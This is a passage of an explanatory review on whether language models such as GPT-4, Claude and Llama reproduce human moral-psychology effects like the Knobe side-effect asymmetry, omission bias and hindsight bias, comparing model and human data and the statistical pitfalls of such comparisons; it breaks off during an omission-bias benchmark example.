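# What human-like moral psychology effects in language models reveal about model cognition

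## What are the moral effects, and why test language models for them?

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong, assign blame, and make choices that may hurt someone. Much of its evidence comes from vignettes, short stories that participants read and judge. A researcher writes versions of a story that differ in one feature, gives them to many people, and compares the answers. If the answers change reliably with that feature, the researcher has found an effect.

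Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about the same stories, and their answers often depend on the same features as people's answers do. Researchers disagree about what this match shows. A model may process the story much as a person does, or it may repeat patterns from the human writing in its training data, or produce whatever answer the experiment seems to call for.

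Moral psychology effects make a better test than plain moral opinions. Almost any model trained on human text will call murder wrong, so researchers learn little when one does. An effect is a difference between two answers, so a model's general tendency to condemn largely cancels out. Some effects are also odd enough that few people would write them down as rules. For example, most adults answer as if bad side effects are intentional and good ones are not, though parents don't teach children this.

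### From a pattern of judgements to a mental process

Psychologists cannot directly observe how people form a moral judgement, so they infer the process from patterns in people's answers. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) shows how much they can learn this way. In one of its stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Cushman varied whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether the hand was burned. He wrote eight versions of the story for each of eight settings. One group of participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another rated how much blame the agent deserved.

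The agent's belief accounted for 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings within a setting, her desire for 21% and the outcome for 3%. The outcome accounted for more of the variation in blame ratings, at 22%, while belief accounted for 50% and desire for 13%.

Two accounts of the mind could explain why both causes and intentions matter for blame. People might combine them in a single calculation, such as "she is to blame if she caused the harm on purpose". Or two processes might compete, one that starts from an injury and traces who caused it, and another that starts from an action and assesses what the agent had in mind. Cushman derived a strange prediction from the second account. If Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, she should get less blame if the partner then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned than if nobody gets hurt, because a real injury prompts people to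 look for its cause, and they find that Jenny didn't cause it. Ratings of blame and punishment did fall markedly when the partner was burned. Ratings of wrongness, which on this account depend only on the agent's mind, fell slightly.

The argument is persuasive because there was little other reason to expect the predicted result. But it also relies on what psychologists already know about people. Cushman could cite evidence that children judge by outcomes before they learn to judge by intentions, and that brain scans show signs of conflict when adults judge accidents. A language model doesn't go through that childhood development, and its training text contains other people's verdicts on similar stories, perhaps even the experiment itself. The same pattern of answers therefore has more possible explanations in a model than in a person.

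### Intention weighting

Intention weighting means judging an act by what the agent meant or believed as well as by what happened. Studies usually cross a neutral or harmful belief with a neutral or harmful outcome. In a story used in *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant, and Grace puts a white substance in the friend's coffee. The table pairs the four versions of this story with average permissibility ratings from *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, where participants judged harm stories of the same four types. Higher numbers mean more permissible.

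| Type of act | Grace believes it is | Her friend | Average permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | lives | 5.86 |
| Accidental harm | sugar | dies | 3.48 |
| Attempted harm | poison | lives | 2.32 |
| Intended harm | poison | dies | 1.29 |

People rate a failed attempt that hurts nobody as worse than an accident that does real damage. A harmful outcome still lowers the rating, by 2.38 points for an innocent agent but only 1.03 for a malicious one. To reproduce this effect, a model would have to match both the order of the ratings and the uneven gaps between them. A program that reacted only to the word "dies" would rate the accident and the murder the same.

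Most designs vary the agent's beliefs but not their desires, and Cushman's results suggest why that is reasonable. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, but merely hoping it is poisoned, with no reason to think so, hardly seems to make serving it wrong.

Accidents are the most revealing case because the person's innocent belief favors leniency while the bad result favors blame. Patil and Trémolière (2021), in *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, found across three studies that people who scored higher on measures of reasoning judged accidents more leniently. They found no such link for attempted or intended harm. A single "human answer" to an accident story is therefore an average over people who resolve this conflict differently.

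One of their stories also shows how easily two effects can get mixed up. Matilda walks past a swimming pool and sees a child about to dive into the shallow end. A label has misled her into thinking it is the deep end, so she says nothing, and the child breaks his neck. The story is about a false belief, but it also involves harm through inaction, which people judge differently from harm through action.

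### Omission bias

Omission bias means judging harm by action worse than equal harm by inaction, or preferring inaction regardless of the outcome. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, demonstrated it with a story about a tennis final. John, a club player, is about to play Ivan Lendl, then a famous professional, and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. The club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it unprompted while John says nothing. In both, John hopes Lendl will fall ill, and Lendl does. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or stays silent, and the wrong driver is fined as a result.

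Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence less immoral than his recommendation, and 68% made the same distinction for the witness. Only one student rated silence as more immoral, in the tennis story. Most of those who drew the distinction and explained it clearly said that John did more to cause the illness by speaking than by staying silent. Cushman and Young (2011) also trace this kind of pattern to how people attribute causes and intentions.

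People may judge silence less harshly because it suggests a weaker wish to do harm. Spranca and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing each student all the endings together, so that John's intention was clearly the same in each. They also ran a follow-up with 36 people in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Thirty-three agreed that John's intention did not differ between the endings. Ten of them still called the recommendation more immoral, and none called the silence more immoral. So the bias remained, but in a much smaller share of people. The follow-up also changed several other things, so it is hard to say how much of the original result came from guesses about intention.

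Another of their experiments concerns the preference for inaction itself. Participants rated treating and not treating a patient whose infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, when the treatment had a 15% chance of causing it. Most preferred the lower risk, but in 13% of comparisons they rated doing nothing higher even though it was riskier. When the experimenters swapped the percentages, making treatment the riskier option, participants rated it higher in only 2% of comparisons.

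Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 people online, but showed each person only one ending of each story. Participants still rated harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. But they also attributed more intention and a larger causal role to the person who acted, a difference that the side-by-side comparison in 1991 was meant to prevent.

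This difference in design matters because researchers usually give a model each version of a story in a separate conversation, without showing it the other version. The 2020 participants are therefore the closer human comparison. If the model rates action as worse than omission, it may be showing true omission bias, or its answer may reflect a reasonable guess that people who act intend the harm more than people who don't.

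### The side-effect asymmetry

The side-effect asymmetry, also called the Knobe effect, is the tendency to call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more often than a foreseen good one. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, had 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

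Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally, and Knobe later put the contrast as 82% against 23%. The size of the asymmetry is the gap between the two shares of "yes" answers:

E = P(yes | harm) − P(yes | help) = 0.82 − 0.23 = 0.59

The result is surprising because the chairman's attitude seems to be the same in both versions. Knobe suggested that people may make a moral judgement before they decide whether he acted intentionally, the reverse of the order one might expect. His participants rated the blame deserved for bad side effects at 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the praise deserved for good ones at only 1.4. Psychologists and philosophers still dispute the explanation.

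They do not dispute the effect. In a military version of the story, where a lieutenant knowingly sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two successful replications of *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, one with a larger effect than the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany who were given the chairman story. There, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional, giving an E of 0.83. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the person held a managerial job. A model with an E of 0.83 would match the German sample but exceed the Manhattan one by 24 percentage points, so anyone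 claiming that a model "matches people" should specify which people.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train a network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At each position t, training reduces −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. After the chairman story and Knobe's question, it may produce an answer, another survey question, or a paragraph in the style of a philosophy paper.

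Developers then train the base model further on example conversations and people's ratings of answers. This produces a fine-tuned model, the kind most of the public uses. This second stage can itself change the model's moral answers, because the people who write the examples and rate the answers have views about what makes a good reply to a moral question.

Neither kind of model stores one fixed answer to a question. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

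P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The experimenter can often set T, a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token almost certain to be drawn, and a high one spreads the chances more evenly. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning affects the verdict.

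Temperature affects any comparison between a model and people. If a model reproduced Knobe's figures exactly at T = 1, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers, then at T = 0.5 it would call the harm intentional about 95% of the time and the help about 8% of the time. E would rise from 0.59 to 0.87 without any change in the model. Knobe's 82% is also a share of people, most of whom would presumably stick to their answer, while a model's 82% is a share of random draws from one system. Agreement on an exact percentage is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles people. Agreement on the direction of an effect, and on how it rises and falls across many different stories, is stronger evidence.

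### Three readings of a match

One reading of such agreement is shared moral processing, in which the model internally represents what Grace believed and what happened to her friend, then combines them to reach a verdict, roughly as a person does. This does not require feelings or brain-like hardware.

A more deflationary explanation is that models have absorbed statistical patterns from human writing, which is full of verdicts in court reports, novels, advice columns and online arguments. Cushman and Young point out that people's intuitive judgements often fit existing legal doctrines and philosophical principles, so some text already spells out something close to the effects. A model could reproduce an effect from patterns in wording without working out what any character believed. The narrowest case is contamination, where the training data contains an experiment's own materials or results.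 The chairman story must be a prime candidate because so many papers reprint it.

The remaining explanation is a demand effect, a change in answers caused by cues about what the experimenter expects. Researchers have long worried about this with human participants, and Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one ending partly because people who see both can work out the comparison and adjust their answers. Even a single story about a stranger's misdeed, followed by a seven-point scale, looks like a psychology experiment. The problem is at least as serious for fine-tuned models, because their training rewards answers that people like.

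The readings make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the test.

| Change | Shared moral processing | Absorbed statistics | Experimental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the story but keep its moral structure | The effect stays | The effect weakens as the wording becomes less familiar, and collapses if it came from memory of the study | The effect stays for as long as the study's purpose is easy to guess |
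| Name the study | Little changes | Answers move towards the published result | Answers move towards whatever result the prompt implies |
| Change the answer format | The stories keep their order, from worst to least bad | Answers drift towards whatever usually follows that kind of question in text | Answers shift when the new format hints at a different "right" answer |
| Alter the model's internals | Changing the represented belief changes the verdict, whatever the story | Changing the represented belief does little, while disrupting word associations or memory does more | Changing what represents the asker's wishes, or the fact of a test, removes the effect |

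Rewording a story is the easiest of these tests to run, but the results are easy to misread. When Knobe changed the setting of his own story from a boardroom to a battlefield, the asymmetry in people's answers fell from 0.59 to 0.47. A similar drop in a model would therefore not prove that it had memorised the chairman story, and a researcher needs human answers to the new stories before drawing that conclusion. It also helps to keep the vocabulary and change the structure. Grace's story can keep the words "poison", "coffee" and "dies" while one clause determines whether she knew about the poison. If the model tracks her belief, its verdict should change when that clause does.

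Naming the study in the prompt can separate memory from demand (the tendency to give the answer the experimenter seems to expect) only if the prompt misreports the result. A prompt that mentions Knobe's actual result both reminds the model of it and hints at the expected answer. If the prompt instead credits Knobe with the opposite result, memory would favour the true result and demand would favour the false one.

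Researchers who change a question's format need to keep its subject the same. They can replace a yes-or-no question with a rating scale, or reverse the question so that "no" becomes the condemning answer, but replacing "how wrong?" with "how much blame?" changes the subject. Cushman's participants answered those two questions differently for good reason, and a model that did the same would be more like people.

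The last test has a rough human counterpart. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, weak electrical stimulation of a brain region that helps people think about other minds changed the role of beliefs in their moral judgements. Such experiments are rare. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* notes that most studies of the region use brain imaging, which yields only correlations. Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene far more precisely. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another. For example, they might copy activations from a run where Grace believes a substance is sugar into one where she believes it is poison. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

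Both readings can be true of the same effect, because absorbed statistics is mainly about where a regularity came from and shared moral processing is about how the model now produces it. For example, a network might well learn to track characters' beliefs because doing so helps it predict how stories continue. Different effects in one model may also need different readings. The model may answer the chairman case from memory, but judge a newly written accident by tracking what the characters believe.

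Even a single value of E can have several causes. Suppose a model's E is 0.80 on the original chairman story, 0.50 on new stories that produce the full effect in people, and 0.35 on those same new stories with a different answer format. Then 0.30 of the original 0.80 depended on the familiar material and 0.15 on the answer format. The remaining 0.35 could come from tracking the agent's attitude or from word associations broad enough to cover the new stories. More rewording may never show which, so tests on the model's internals become necessary.

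## Which human moral effects do language models reproduce?

Researchers first compared models with people by checking whether their ratings correlated. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral judgements of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with existing human ratings and found a strong correlation, which led some researchers to suggest that models could stand in for human participants. That same year, Nie and colleagues asked several models and people whether certain acts were permissible and found less than 50% agreement, according to *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

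Neither comparison measures an effect, because a model can agree closely with people overall and still differ from them in how its answers change between two versions of a story.

### How a high correlation can hide a wrong effect

A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose people rate blame from 0 to 7 for three careless acts, each with a lucky and an unlucky ending. The table compares invented ratings from people with those from three imaginary models.

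| Story and ending | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook forgets a pan, no damage | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cook forgets a pan, kitchen damaged | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cyclist runs a red light, nobody hurt | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cyclist runs a red light, pedestrian hurt | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Drunk driver, nobody hurt | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Drunk driver, pedestrian hurt | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
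| **Effect of a bad ending** | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| **Correlation with people (r)** | | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Model A ignores the ending, Model B reverses its effect and Model C triples it. All three models' ratings correlate almost perfectly with people's, because ratings differ by up to five points between acts, while the ending changes people's ratings by only half a point. The correlation depends almost entirely on ranking the three acts correctly, so a high one like GPT-3.5's mostly shows that a model can tell grave wrongs from minor ones.

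Effect sizes can mislead too. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers around them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Chu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a news report about a fatal crash in a semi-automated car, caused either by the human driver or by the automated driving system. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, 325 people in China had blamed the machine and its manufacturer slightly more than the human driver. Their average ratings were 7.92 and 7.42 on a ten-point scale (d = 0.27). GPT-4's ratings differed in the same direction but by more, averaging 9.01 and 8.30 (d = 0.99).

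GPT-4's effect size (d) is almost four times the human one, but the gap between its average answers is only 1.4 times as large (0.71 points against 0.50). Most of the difference in d comes from the spread of answers, which was about 1.8 points among people and 0.7 for GPT-4. With the human spread, GPT-4's d would be about 0.38. So a model that "exaggerates" an effect may have a larger gap between its average answers than people do, less variation in its answers, or both. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference between the two drivers.

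### Eight experiments on four models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested for effects directly by running eight published experiments on four fine-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro. All four were first released in 2023, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

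The experiments covered side effects, deception, basic moral values, rule-breaking, consent, causation and hindsight (two studies). For each one, the team collected about 100 responses per model, or 200 for consent, and compared them with existing human data. They told the models to answer with a number and no explanation. They chose fairly high temperatures so that the answers would vary, and raised GPT-4's from its default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers had barely differed in early trials.

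In most of the studies, they then averaged each model's answers to each version of a story and correlated these averages with the human ones. They also repeated the original statistical tests on each model's answers, which is more useful because it shows whether the effect appeared.

### The side-effect asymmetry

In the side-effect study, the models read Knobe's chairman story, rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and then said whether he had acted intentionally. The human data came from a 2021 replication by Cova and colleagues, whose participants answered in the same order.

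GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 labeled the harm intentional every time and the help intentional never, so the size of their asymmetry, E, was 1.00, the largest possible value. Llama 2 showed a smaller but reliable effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.39. Knobe's original percentages give a V of about 0.59.

All four models also assigned more blame for the harm than praise for the help, as people do. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more of both than people did. Claude 2.1 gave a praise rating of 3 every time, and its ratings differed much less between the two versions of the story than people's or the other models' did. Yet its answers about intention were as extreme as GPT-4's. This is weak evidence against the idea that a model's answer about intention simply follows the strength of its moral rating, because yes-or-no answers don't show how close a model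 came to giving the other answer.

The order of the questions may matter more for a model than for a person. A model's blame rating becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next answer, so a high rating could make "intentional" more likely. People's answers are also linked. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, who also asked about blame or praise first, found that Germans who called the harm intentional gave an average blame rating of 5.34 out of 6, compared with 3.70 among those who did not. The comparison between models and people is fair because both answered in the same order, but the models might have answered differently if asked about intention first.

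GPT-3.5, an older model, did not reproduce even the gap between blame and praise. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it gave the harmful chairman the maximum blame in every run and the helpful one the maximum praise in 516 of 520, whereas Knobe's participants had given the helpful chairman little praise. The paper introduced the term "correct answer" effect for this uniformity, in which a model answers a matter of opinion as if there were only one right answer. Almeida and colleagues also found the effect in several of their experiments.

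### Exaggerated compared with whom?

Almeida and colleagues conclude that models tend to exaggerate human effects. For the side-effect asymmetry, how much they exaggerate depends heavily on which people are the baseline. The table compares an E of 1.00 with four human figures. The last two are predictions for particular groups, made with the statistical model that Schmidt-Petri and colleagues fitted to their German sample.

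| Human baseline | Harm intentional | Help intentional | E | Excess of a model with E = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe's 78 people in Manhattan | 82% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Random sample of 2,295 people in Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| German-born women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation | 96.6% | 1.3% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Religiously affiliated male first-generation immigrants with children under nine | 71.2% | 42.9% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

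GPT-4's answers look greatly exaggerated compared with those of Knobe's sample, but only moderately exaggerated compared with those of the German sample, in which 92.5% denied that the help was intentional. They nearly match the answers of one group within the German sample.

The German sample gives the most precise figures, but it may not be the right baseline. Its participants read a shortened version of the story in German, whereas Almeida and colleagues used the English text, and almost 90% of Llama 2's training data was in English. The share of Germans who called the harm intentional was also higher than in any earlier study of the chairman story. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ, but also note that the earlier studies used convenience samples, often small ones, and that about half of those studies have margins of error that overlap with the German sample's.

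The models' answers are strangely uniform even against the German baseline. If 50 randomly chosen Germans read each version of the story, then at the German rates all 50 would call the harm intentional and all 50 would say the help was not intentional only about once in 7,500 attempts. If everyone came from the group with the strongest predicted asymmetry, this would happen about once in 11 attempts. The three models' answers therefore look less like those of a population than like repeated answers from one narrow kind of respondent.

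### Deception, hindsight and consent

In the other experiments, how closely the models matched people depended on the topic. The table gives the models' correlations with people's average answers in five of these experiments. A dash means the model gave too few usable answers.

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.96 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Rule-breaking | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
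| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Consent | 0.58 | 0.13 | – | 0.39 |

The deception experiment used three stories, each written so that lying would seem forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In one, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that the son has just been killed. In the forbidden version, the doctor wants to deceive her because he is too busy to comfort her. In the permissible version, she has less than an hour to live and the doctor wants her to die peacefully. In the obligatory version, a different patient will recover unless she gets upset, and her sister hides from her that her son has broken his leg.

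GPT-4 and Gemini Pro largely chose the expected answers, so they responded to more than the presence of a lie. But GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in six of the nine versions, whereas between 10% and 40% of people didn't choose the expected answer in each. GPT-4 was also less willing than people to call a lie obligatory, even when telling the truth would lead to a death. Its correlation of 0.96 is calculated from only nine averages and doesn't reflect either difference.

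The hindsight experiments tested whether a bad outcome affects judgements of the conduct that led to it. If two friends drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge the one who did more harshly, partly because the accident seems more likely in hindsight. In the first experiment, participants estimated the risk of a bad outcome, learned whether it had happened, and then rated its probability again, along with the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. They also rated how much reason the person had to expect the outcome.

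People who learned of a bad outcome gave harsher ratings on most of these questions, with effects of at most d = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six ratings changed, with d between 1.43 and 5.97. Claude's effect on negligence was 5.77. The effects in these three models were in the same direction as in people but far larger, and the models' responses correlated with people's at 0.71 to 0.84. Gemini Pro showed the effect only in its two ratings of risk, but it gave just 28 usable responses.

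A second experiment showed each participant both outcomes, which lets people notice that the conduct was identical. The outcome then had less effect on people's ratings, though all six still differed reliably. GPT-4's ratings of blame and punishment also still differed, but its ratings of probability, expectation, recklessness and negligence no longer differed at all. It put the probability at 50% in all 99 usable responses, whatever the outcome. Its correlation with the human ratings rose to 0.96, even though it reproduced only two of the six human effects.

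The scales probably explain much of this. Some questions used a scale from 0 to 100 and others a scale from 1 to 7, so a model could get a high correlation just by giving larger numbers on the larger scale.

Gemini Pro also showed no reliable difference on those four ratings, or on blame and punishment, but it gave only 27 usable responses. Claude 2.1 kept large effects on five ratings, and its effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37. Most of Llama 2's effects also grew. Developers had trained all four models on human feedback, so the use of human feedback can't explain why GPT-4 behaved as if it had noticed the comparison and corrected for it while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 did not.

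The models came closer to people when judging rule-breaking. The experiment varied whether someone broke the wording of a rule, whether they defeated its purpose, and whether that purpose was good or bad. The participants, 127 students on an Irish law course, were more likely to say that someone had broken a rule if the person had defeated a good purpose, but defeating a bad purpose made little difference. All four models showed this pattern, and their answers varied nearly as much as people's, so these models often give uniform answers, but not always.

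Models and people clearly differed in their judgments of consent. In the stories, someone agreed to a medical procedure, sex or a police search. That person either thought carefully first, could have done so but didn't, or was incapable of careful thought. Human participants rated consent as slightly more valid when the person could have thought carefully but didn't (6.38) than when the person did (5.98). The models reversed this order. The human difference narrowly missed statistical significance when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed it, but the models' answers still fit the standard academic view that valid consent must be autonomous better than they fit ordinary opinion.

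### Do newer models come closer?

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve classic experiments, including Knobe's, and ran them on ten newer models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the ten are small, fast versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Within the group, however, larger models did no better.

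Their scoring avoids the problem in the invented example above, because it compares the sizes of effects, not raw ratings. With μ for the average effect size, σ for the spread of effect sizes, and the subscripts a and h for the model and people, the score is:

score = ρ × 2σₐσₕ / (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²)

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between the model's effects and people's. It is high when the effects that are strong in people are also strong in the model. The second factor is 1 only if the model's effects have the same average and spread as people's. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model produces 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the score is only 0.03.

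Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the best score, 0.265, when instructed to play a human participant. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect replication with real people would score about 0.93, since human samples are noisy too. The main weakness was the first factor, which never rose above 0.31. Some models got the average effect size roughly right but did not reproduce which effects were large and which were small.

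A separate score estimated the probability that the model and human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. It averaged 0.40 across the single-model tests. Individual scores clustered near 0 and 1, so the models tended either to reproduce an effect or to miss it almost entirely. Finding one well-known effect in a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will show another.

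These averages pool Knobe's experiment with others on bargaining, first impressions and risky choices, so they don't show how well the newer models reproduced the side-effect asymmetry. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the asymmetry in fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

### Intention weighting remains largely untested

Researchers have paid much less attention to whether models weigh intentions against outcomes. A direct test would compare how models judge accidental and attempted harm, as in the story where Grace either unknowingly poisons her friend or tries to and fails. Such tests are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026, and the closest studies each measure something else.

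High overall agreement with people doesn't show that a model reproduces a specific moral effect. If a model matched the human permissibility ratings for the four types of act but swapped those for accidental harm (3.48) and attempted harm (2.32), it would rate accidental harm as worse than attempted harm, yet its ratings would still have a correlation of 0.88 with people's.

The hindsight experiments cover half of the necessary design, because they change the outcome but not the person's conduct or knowledge. The large effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 suggest that these models might judge accidents too harshly. But the stories are about people who take a risk, not people who innocently hold a false belief, and none describes a failed attempt to do harm.

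*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) comes closer to testing intention. It compares people with GPT-4 and Claude 2 on eight versions of moral dilemmas, varying whether the harm was a means to the goal or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from action or inaction. Both people and models rated harm used as a means as less permissible and more intentional than harm as a side effect, which shows that the models have some sensitivity to the structure of a plan. However, someone who foresees a harmful side effect has no false belief about what will happen, so the comparison can't show how a model treats false beliefs.

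*CORDA* (2026) gives models a ranking of moral priorities to apply. When the ranking called for minimising total harm, models followed it more readily if they only had to pull a lever than if they had to harm someone directly for a transplant. People make similar distinctions, but the two cases differ in several ways, including how direct the harm is and whether it is a means of saving others. The paper suggests that the models may simply have learned to avoid anything that looks like harm.

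*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) suggests that a model can match people's verdicts while attributing different motives to the characters. A good test would therefore measure both how the model judges Grace and what beliefs and desires it attributes to her.

A study should also measure judgments of wrongness and blame separately, as Cushman did. Kupfer et al. (2026) point out in *Mental states* that outcomes can also change what people infer about someone's mind. If a model condemned Grace for an accident, it might be giving the death too much weight, or it might have inferred from the death that she knew about the poison. Only a separate question about her beliefs could distinguish these two explanations.

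## Is a model's preference for inaction a moral bias or a habit of answering?

Omission bias is difficult to measure in a language model because researchers usually describe a situation and ask whether someone should act. A model that prefers inaction answers "no", but so does a model that tends to answer "no" for reasons unrelated to morality.

In the studies of models, unlike in the tennis story, the model makes a decision or gives advice, so the studies measure a preference for doing nothing regardless of its outcome.

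### People and models on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with fine-tuned models in three studies. In the first, a representative US sample of 285 people and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models had to either advise someone or answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

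Thirteen of the 22 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow an assisted suicide. In each, the option with the better overall result broke a moral rule. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan reports that they leaned towards inaction whether or not acting would break a rule. This suggests that they weren't simply following rules, although doing so would also often lead a model to recommend inaction, because many moral rules forbid an action.

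The other nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as when people decide whether to save water in a drought. Here the models were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it required none they chose it 99.25% of the time on average. Their extra altruism therefore came almost entirely from cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing.

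404 Media's example is a person who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. If the question is "Do you stay?", the inactive answer is "yes", so a habit of answering "no" could not produce a 99.25% rate of inaction. That would be good evidence for a real preference for inaction, but the experiment may have worded the question differently from this news report.

The second study, with 474 people, tested the wording directly. Cheung and colleagues rewrote the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the choice stayed the same. The models again preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, so their advice changed with the wording. Both biases appeared again in the third study, with 491 people, which used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and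 ask who was in the wrong.

In those everyday conflicts, according to 404 Media, the yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models' bias was about two to seven times as large as people's.

Cheung and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning produces both biases. Whatever causes them, a test can separate the two only if it varies both which option counts as doing nothing and which answer word goes with that option.

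### Four questions instead of two

The table adapts an example from 404 Media about a roommate who needs help. In one situation you are on an important call, so helping means leaving it. In the other you are with your roommate and the call has not started, so helping means staying where you are. The last three columns show how three imaginary models would answer.

| Situation | Question | Always prefers inaction | Always answers "no" | Always prefers to help |
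|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No | No | Yes |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the helpful model changes its answer between the two "leave" questions, so they distinguish it from the other two models. The model that prefers inaction and the model that habitually answers "no" both answer "no" each time. The "stay" questions distinguish these two, because there the inactive option is "yes".

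A researcher who asks only the "leave" questions will therefore count any pull towards "no" as omission bias. Suppose a model chooses inaction 90% of the time on the "leave" questions and 50% on the "stay" questions. The average, 70%, is the better estimate of how often it prefers inaction, and the extra 20 points on the "leave" questions come from the pull towards "no".

### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing models, built from 218 scenarios that each come in two versions. In one scenario, you hit a deer with your car and badly injure it, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the first version, the friend will act only if you ask, and the question is whether you will have them euthanize the deer. In the second, the friend will euthanize the deer unless you object, and the question is whether you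 will stop them.

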